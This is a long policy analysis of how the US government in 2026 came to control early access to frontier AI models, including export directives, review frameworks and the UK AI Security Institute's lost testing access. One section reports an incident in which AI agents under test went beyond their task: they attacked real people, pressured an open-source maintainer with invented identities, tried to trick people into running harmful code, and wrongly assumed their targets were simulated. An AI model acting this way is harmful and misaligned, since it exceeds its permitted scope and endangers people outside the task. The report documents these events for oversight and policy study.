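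In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a process based on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while still building the model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

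The order places the 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release that press accounts usually mention. The sequence is therefore the US government, then trusted partners, then everyone else. The order does not mention AISI or any foreign government, so it is unclear whether a foreign tester would count as a trusted partner. If it would, a developer that followed the process would give the model to the US government before giving it to AISI. The US-first review that the White House wanted in September is closer to this text than to anything reported about CAISI's agreements.

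The order also has a clause stating that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, secured the clause to stop the biggest labs from capturing their regulator, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June explained.

The clause only prevents agencies from using that one section of the order as their authority for mandatory licensing, although a White House official later argued that the order bars such licensing. Elsewhere in the order, Trump left intact the powers that agencies already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring the clause. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to impose a licence requirement on two AI models.

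The order gives ONCD only an advisory role. The National Cyber Director, who heads the office, takes part in consultations on the voluntary process and on the NSA's decisions about which models that process covers. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. ONCD had good reason to talk to OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models in September, but this order gave it no authority to tell them who could receive one.

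### The export control directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Bloomberg saw the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

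The passages Bloomberg quoted from the directive contain no exception for allied governments, and Axios described it as blocking foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. On its face, the directive would have required a licence for AISI too.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main partners, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told the administration, and officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The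 letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had to comply immediately and, as it later explained, had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The administration seems to have understood the effect. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

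### How giving a foreigner access can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

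Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore describes the tool as familiar, but it calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

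Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An American engineer who shows a controlled design to a British colleague in California may therefore have exported it to Britain. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

The rule fits AI models well if a company hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Ordinary users send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights, so it is much less clear that the company has released any technology to them.

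Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone question a model does not release controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule even excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance to question a model should count as one.

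Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. They can do this by distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be a controlled export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But this argument would justify controls on dangerous answers much more easily than a ban on all foreign users. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use, since in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

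The rule Lutnick cited was another weak point. It concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreign nationals. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. He also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the order in a letter on 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process of interagency review and public notice, and whether other available models had the same capability. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

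The directive was a legal order, and Anthropic obeyed it, but its legal basis was uncertain. The same uncertainty would apply if a British tester used a model remotely. If a company sent a model's weights to London, it would be much harder to argue that nothing had been exported.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to a US official, they wanted to prove the problem was already solved, but CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often.

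Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

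Lutnick's second letter came with conditions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The detailed terms are not public. In the letter's final paragraph, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce reserves the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Commerce set no criteria for reimposing a licence requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

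Anthropic published its own commitments at the same time. It promised US agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It did not promise that those agencies would be the only testers or the first.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations even after the licence requirement ended, while it coordinated wider access with the government. This informal understanding is probably a better guide to the September request than the earlier directive. By July, Washington could influence which foreigners received an Anthropic model without issuing an order, though Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access.

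### The request to limit GPT-5.6

ONCD and the White House's science office made their June request to OpenAI while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. OpenAI has confirmed this request on the record, unlike the September one. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The group had around 20 members, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

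Accounts differ on how much say officials had over who was in the group. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relaying a report in The Information, described the administration as approving customers case by case. OpenAI may have used a softer word for the same arrangement, or it may have told officials who the partners were without needing their approval.

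OpenAI complied because it believed this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. But it did not think this kind of process should "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

The wide release came on 9 July, after CAISI had done more testing and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

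Lutnick had used different language the week before, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Fable 5 had been under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 had not. But a company trying to work out whether its next model needed approval would still have got mixed signals.

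The June request about GPT-5.6 is the closest precedent for the one in September. ONCD was reportedly behind both, and no outlet reports that it cited a legal power either time. But the first request delayed a product OpenAI wanted to sell, and the company said so publicly. The September request concerned a foreign government's testers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would discuss it.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

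In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had called for in the June executive order. Companies and agencies report flaws to Gold Eagle, which checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs. The White House (2026) described the clearinghouse as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The launch announcement does not mention approving access to AI models.

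Two anonymous sources told CNBC that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The companies would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent for its own cyber model. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

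The report and the denial could both be accurate. The official was talking about releases and CNBC about lists of partners, and the June order invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. If a company proposes a list and officials object to some of the names, the White House can call that voluntary collaboration while the company sees it as an approval process. The evidence that Gold Eagle has the power to approve partners is thin, because it comes from an anonymous source and doesn't fit the clearinghouse's published purpose. The list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June is much better documented, and it was based on export control law.

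No account of the partner lists mentions AISI or any other foreign tester. If testers had needed to be on an approved list, Washington could have kept AISI out by leaving it off. ONCD reportedly made a separate request in September, which suggests that the lists did not cover testers or that officials did not think the lists were enough.

### The August framework for closed models

The executive order's deadline for the voluntary process passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later the White House presented a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The text is unpublished and known only from press reports.

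Those reports describe a review of closed models, which developers keep under their control and offer to customers as a service. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. A group of officials from different parts of the administration runs the review.

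The framework apparently exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggested that the exemption was meant to help American companies compete with China. The exemption also concentrates the review on a few companies, notably OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI can test properly only with their help. AISI could download an open-weight model on the day of its release without permission.

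During the review, the submitted model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios as quoted by Nolan. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company that had accepted the framework could hardly have given the same model to a foreign institute during the 30-day review. The September request might then have done little more than remind the companies of what they had agreed to in August. However, no outlet has reported that the framework mentions foreign testers, and the question can't be settled until the text is published.

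Critics objected to the framework for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the tech companies could not protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, outside "the national security apparatus".

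### Could a company have refused?

On paper, a company could have refused ONCD's request without breaking any known law. The companies' agreements with CAISI, the executive order and the August framework were all voluntary, as far as anyone has reported, and the White House insisted in July that companies decide how to release their models. It would be odd if a company could sell a model worldwide whenever it liked but needed permission to show it to a British tester.

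The pressure came from what might follow a refusal. Anthropic had already turned down one request, on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that its refusal had prompted the export control letter. Sacks gave a similar account. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown the government a serious flaw in the safeguards, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

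Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow way around the safeguards that revealed minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

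The two sides disagreed about the danger, but both say that officials made an informal demand and that a binding order followed the same day. Anthropic's lawyers would have remembered that sequence in September.

Commerce could have tried to impose a licence requirement again. It had explicitly reserved the right to do so if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included cooperating on protocols for future models. If the unpublished terms covered who tests a model and when, a refusal in September might have counted as a breach, but no one has reported such a term. OpenAI had not had to make comparable promises to get a model back, but Commerce doesn't need a prior agreement to send an "is informed" letter.

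A new directive would have been harder to justify than the old one. In June the government could cite a reported flaw in the safeguards of a product on public sale. AISI is a professional tester for an allied government, and the rule Lutnick used in June concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. A company might well have won in court. But Anthropic lost access to its two best models within hours of the June letter, and few companies would accept a repeat to defend another country's access to their models for testing.

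Government contracts were another source of pressure. OpenAI had a contract to provide AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed it one day after the administration acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of a similar contract. The Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were fighting over the label in federal court.

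When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Anthropic therefore had less military business left to lose than OpenAI, but more reason to expect that officials would treat a refusal as hostility. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Anthropic as singled out to be the public example of what the US government can do.

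Critics thought this made the word "voluntary" misleading. The Center for American Progress argued that the June directive was an implicit threat to every later frontier model, although it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Spencer Fane, writing from the viewpoint of companies that buy AI services, similarly concluded that directives backed by criminal penalties make a voluntary framework coercive in practice.

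The administration replied that it had treated Anthropic's models differently because they were more dangerous. In June an official said that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's capability level, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). GPT-5.6 does not fit this argument well. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, yet OpenAI never received a directive. The obvious difference is that OpenAI cooperated. An administration official could say this proves that compulsion is unnecessary when a company behaves responsibly, while a critic could say it shows that the alternative to cooperating was a directive. The record supports both readings, and under either one a company has reason to cooperate.

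The September request was also easy to accept. Limiting GPT-5.6 delayed OpenAI's sales by about two weeks, and the June directive took Anthropic's best models away from every customer. Keeping a model from AISI delayed no launch and lost no customers, though the company gave up AISI's help in finding weaknesses and some goodwill in London. Even if Anthropic did hold back Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked, it may not have needed much persuading.

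## Do the stated reasons fit the record?

The senior official who spoke to Politico gave three reasons for the September request: US systems had to be secure before partners received a model, the developers were American, and Washington had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. The security problem is real, but British testing adds little to it. The developers' nationality explains why Washington expected to see the models early, but not why Britain should have to wait. The claim that the policy covered every new model conflicts with AISI's record of early testing, unless the policy was only a few months old.

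No outlet reports that the official mentioned AISI's July 2026 security incident, in which AI agents being tested acted against real people. The incident was arguably a better reason for caution than those the official gave.

### Securing US systems first

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an intruder can use to break in. It stays dangerous until the maker writes a fix and users install it, which can take a large organisation weeks. An AI model that is good at finding flaws therefore helps whoever has it first. Defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, while attackers can use it to find flaws and exploit them before the fixes are installed. A government that expects such a model to spread has good reason to want its own defenders to have it first.

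The security reason that the official gave Politico predates the September request. Anthropic had already acted on it in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the general public and gave it to the members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that ONCD held two meetings around the end of April on the security concerns raised by Mythos and other advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. The June request to limit GPT-5.6 had the same rationale. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, a source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered that model "on par" with Mythos.

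The AI Security Institute's own measurements support the case for hurrying. In July 2026 it reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders may have only about half a year before criminals can download something as capable as today's best closed models and run it with no developer watching. A one-month head start is a useful share of that time.

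But British testing would endanger American networks only if someone used AISI's access to attack them, or if AISI lost control of that access. Deliberate British misuse is hard to imagine. Britain and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use advanced AI. If AISI's testers found a serious flaw in software that American agencies use, they could presumably warn those agencies through established channels. The testers normally work on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and don't look for flaws in anyone's real systems.

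The two countries' institutes also work together on testing. In September 2025 AISI described its collaboration with CAISI on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as a success. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That comparison required results on the American models, which suggests the institutes were still sharing sensitive findings two months before Politico's story.

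British testing can also make American systems safer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations of frontier models. When a developer repairs a safeguard before launch, American users benefit as well as British ones.

The security reason is stronger if it concerns the particular versions that AISI tests. Developers sometimes let AISI switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests. A stolen login to such a version would be more useful to a criminal than an ordinary subscription, and an accident with it could do more damage. An official might reasonably want American experts to examine such a version before anyone abroad did. However, the same worry applies to every outsider who receives a model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic was giving Mythos 5.1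 to vetted organisations in the United States at the time. Adding AISI, which is run by an allied government, would have increased the risk only slightly.

Washington's later conduct doesn't suggest that it considered the danger grave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The hold was probably longer if it explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Even so, the Straits Times account of the reversal mentions no security work that American agencies completed in the meantime.

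### American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, which gives Washington a reasonable claim to see their models early. The Bletchley testing statement gave governments a particular role in arranging tests of models developed in their own countries. But a model's American origin doesn't make it more dangerous for Britain to have. It would also be as much a reason to withhold a harmless model as a dangerous one, so it doesn't support the security argument.

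Nationality had also not stopped American companies from making their own arrangements with Britain. On 5 May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards. Axios reported CAISI's new testing agreement with Microsoft the same day.

Google DeepMind would be an awkward case for a rule based on nationality. It has an American parent but is headquartered in London, and it signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025. If the rule covered every American-owned developer, British officials might have had to wait for the US government to review a model built partly in London. It is unclear whether the White House ever applied the rule that broadly.

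The remark probably does describe the administration's priorities accurately, though. The June directive had shut out all foreign nationals, including those of allies, and when Mythos 5 became available again, only American organisations got access. An official used to those arrangements might have thought it obvious that the American government should go first.

### A policy for every new frontier model

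AISI's blog records British pre-release tests of American models going back to 2024. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A year later AISI published results on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It had tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods.

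In April 2026 AISI also evaluated Mythos Preview while Anthropic was keeping it from the public. This is especially hard to reconcile with the official's account, because the purpose of the restricted release was to give defenders a head start, and a foreign government's testers still had access to the model. AISI later tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their launches.

These tests would contradict a policy of keeping new models from Britain until release, but not necessarily a policy of American review first. In the joint tests of 2024 both governments had the model early, and the Americans could have received it a few days before the British without anyone disclosing it. The British test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a clearer exception to American review first, because Anthropic had no American testing agreement yet. But that test took place under President Biden, and the official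 was presumably talking about the Trump administration.

The US government may well have examined every important model since 2024 without objecting to AISI testing them at the same time. The official's statement would then be true but a poor defence of the request, because the practice it described had never required Britain to wait.

A recent policy fits the record better. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that ONCD had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a planned executive order giving intelligence and other agencies a role in reviewing advanced models. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Later that month, OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary process it called for did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Axios, citing The Information, quoted a memo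 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would work towards a more sustainable approach to future releases. He probably would not have written that if the policy were settled.

In July the rules were still unclear. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said OpenAI and Anthropic had "until now" decided for themselves who received early access to their models. A rule that US testers must get models first would also have fitted badly with the White House's assurance in July that companies controlled their own releases, although giving a model to a tester isn't quite the same as releasing it.

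The White House presented its framework for reviewing closed models on 4 August. If the policy began then, it was seven weeks old when the official described it to Politico, and "every new frontier model" meant a handful of releases. One of these was GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested early anyway. The official most likely made a rule that was a few weeks or months old sound like established practice.

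### AISI's security incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, and it disclosed the incident on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

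In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took action against outsiders. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in a sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to pressure the person who approved changes, who refused. It also tried to trick other people into running harmful code. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents working on the same challenge found and used.

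AISI's investigation found no resulting harm in the real world, but AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, three days earlier. AISI caught it through general network monitoring because it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

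AISI had itself given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider that choice as models became more capable. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, and mistakes in some prompts made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits. Those mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions.

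Later work suggested that the models were a large part of the problem. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

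AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC. It could now resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

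This could plausibly have led to the White House request. A foreign institute had run an American model on the open internet without the model's usual filters, and the model had attacked public software of a kind that American organisations also use. As a cybersecurity office, ONCD would have had good reason to take notice. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after the incident, and Washington reportedly reversed its decision ten days after AISI announced that it was resuming work.

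But only the timing supports this explanation. No source reports that the White House cited the incident, and IBTimes UK found no statement from Anthropic connecting it with the decision on Mythos 5.1. The official's silence about the incident also counts against the explanation, because the request would have been much easier to defend in public as a response to a recent security failure than as a preference for American companies. AISI had already published the details, so a wish to spare an ally embarrassment probably doesn't explain the silence.

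Other testers had similar trouble and kept their access. CyberScoop reported an incident on 29 July at Irregular, during a cyber test of OpenAI's models. OpenAI, at least, responded by announcing a review of its procedures for outside testing rather than by excluding testers. The review includes how it handles requests for internet access and when a test should stop. In September OpenAI still published Irregular's cyber results on GPT-6 Astra, and it also let AISI test Astra's alignment.

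The incident may still have affected Mythos 5.1 without White House involvement. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, so it could not have run them on the model before its release on 1 September, even with full access. Anthropic might therefore have seen less point in supplying AISI with a model for cybersecurity work. The pause probably also explains why OpenAI's system card for Astra contains AISI's alignment results but no AISI cyber results.

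### Fear of model theft

An outside tester gives thieves another place to attack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the think tank RUSI, lists intellectual property theft, manipulation of models and adversaries using models as weapons among the dangers. The rules for managing these risks are also weak. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the central finding of the full report, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, is a lack of common vocabulary and procedures, with large differences in access between countries and companies.

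This research supports a general concern about testers, but it doesn't show that AISI is less secure than an American tester. RUSI presented outside access as valuable and concluded that governments and companies should make it secure. The White House could have drawn on the research, but no source connects it with the September request.

What a thief could take from AISI depends on what the developer provides. Accounts of AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic mention special access but not copies of the weights. A thief who got into AISI might therefore be able to use a model with its filters off until someone noticed and closed the account. That would be serious, but much less so than losing the model itself. In July AISI cut off its own staff's access to its most capable models soon after discovering the incident, so it can act quickly when it knows about a problem.

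Theft would be close to the official's stated reason if "US systems" meant the AI models rather than American computer networks. Otherwise, theft has less support as an explanation than the July incident, which at least happened shortly before AISI did not receive a model.

### The quarrel over AI rules

Two days before Politico's story, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain in a speech at the United Nations to working towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. President Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, and the two governments disagreed about AI at the UN that week. Given this sequence, readers could easily see the request as a punishment, or as an attempt to deny evidence to a government that wanted more rules.

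Again, only the timing suggests a connection between the dispute and the request, and it fits poorly. Three weeks before Burnham's speech, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. If the White House request led to that decision, the speech can't have caused the request, although an older disagreement about regulation might have contributed. The dispute could more easily explain why someone told Politico about the request that week.

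AISI would also have been an odd target. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It also named an American government body, apparently CAISI under a new name, as a partner in its work. Withholding models would have hurt the part of the British government that worked most closely with American companies, while ministers could still have argued for international rules without AISI.

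Britain continued to argue for international regulation. Butcher reported on 11 October that it was preparing to call for such regulation just as Washington restored AISI's access. If the White House imposed the hold to change Britain's position, it lifted the hold before that position changed.

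## What would Britain lose by testing later than Washington?

A delay of a few days would mainly make AISI's tests shallower and leave the developer less time to fix the problems AISI found. If AISI had to wait for the release, criminals could start using a model at the same time as British officials started testing it. If AISI never got the model, British ministers would know only what the developer and the American government chose to tell them. Other testers could do some of AISI's work, but their results on GPT-6 Astra suggest that they would miss some of what AISI finds.

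### How a pre-release test runs

The developer first chooses which version of the model testers can use. The final version often doesn't exist yet, so testers may get a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

The version of a model that testers receive largely determines what they can learn, and a full test needs the model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to both versions of Astra. AISI tested Astra with the cyber classifiers off because the classifiers would have blocked the activity it wanted to measure, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

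The time allowed for testing can be very short. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could run large numbers of tests on only two of those days. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of days AISI had. A single run can take more than a day. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before it first broke into a web browser.

AISI has tested models in the main areas of risk since at least May 2024, when AISI published its first results on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and on safeguards. The tests differ by field:

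- For cyber attack, testers set puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. They also use cyber ranges, which require the model to chain many steps together.
- In biology and chemistry, they ask whether a model can solve the practical problems that hold up laboratory work. SecureBio gave Astra questions about failed virology experiments and had it rebuild biological AI models from published papers.
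- To test safeguards, they try to get forbidden help and also count how many harmless requests the model refuses. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.
- For unwanted behaviour, they put the model in a simulated job where it could cheat, deceive or do damage, and watch what it does without being told to misbehave.

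The developer needs the test results early enough to repair the model or its safeguards. The British government also gets the results. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. The public sees only some of the results, in the developer's system card and AISI's own reports. AISI published its fuller report on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

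### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and their joint report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. AISI's short summaries of the two tests don't mention any changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made before launch. But the tests show that two governments can examine a model in the same period, so the United States can test early without delaying the British review.

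### Claude Mythos Preview

Early access to Mythos Preview let AISI check whether the model really had the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict it. AISI was well placed to do so because it had run the same cyber tests on earlier models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

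Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The ranges were easier than many real networks because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

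AISI doesn't report that Anthropic changed the model because of these results, and there is no evidence that they led Anthropic to restrict access to it. The test was more useful to British organisations. AISI advised them to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and referred them to an NCSC scheme for basic protection.

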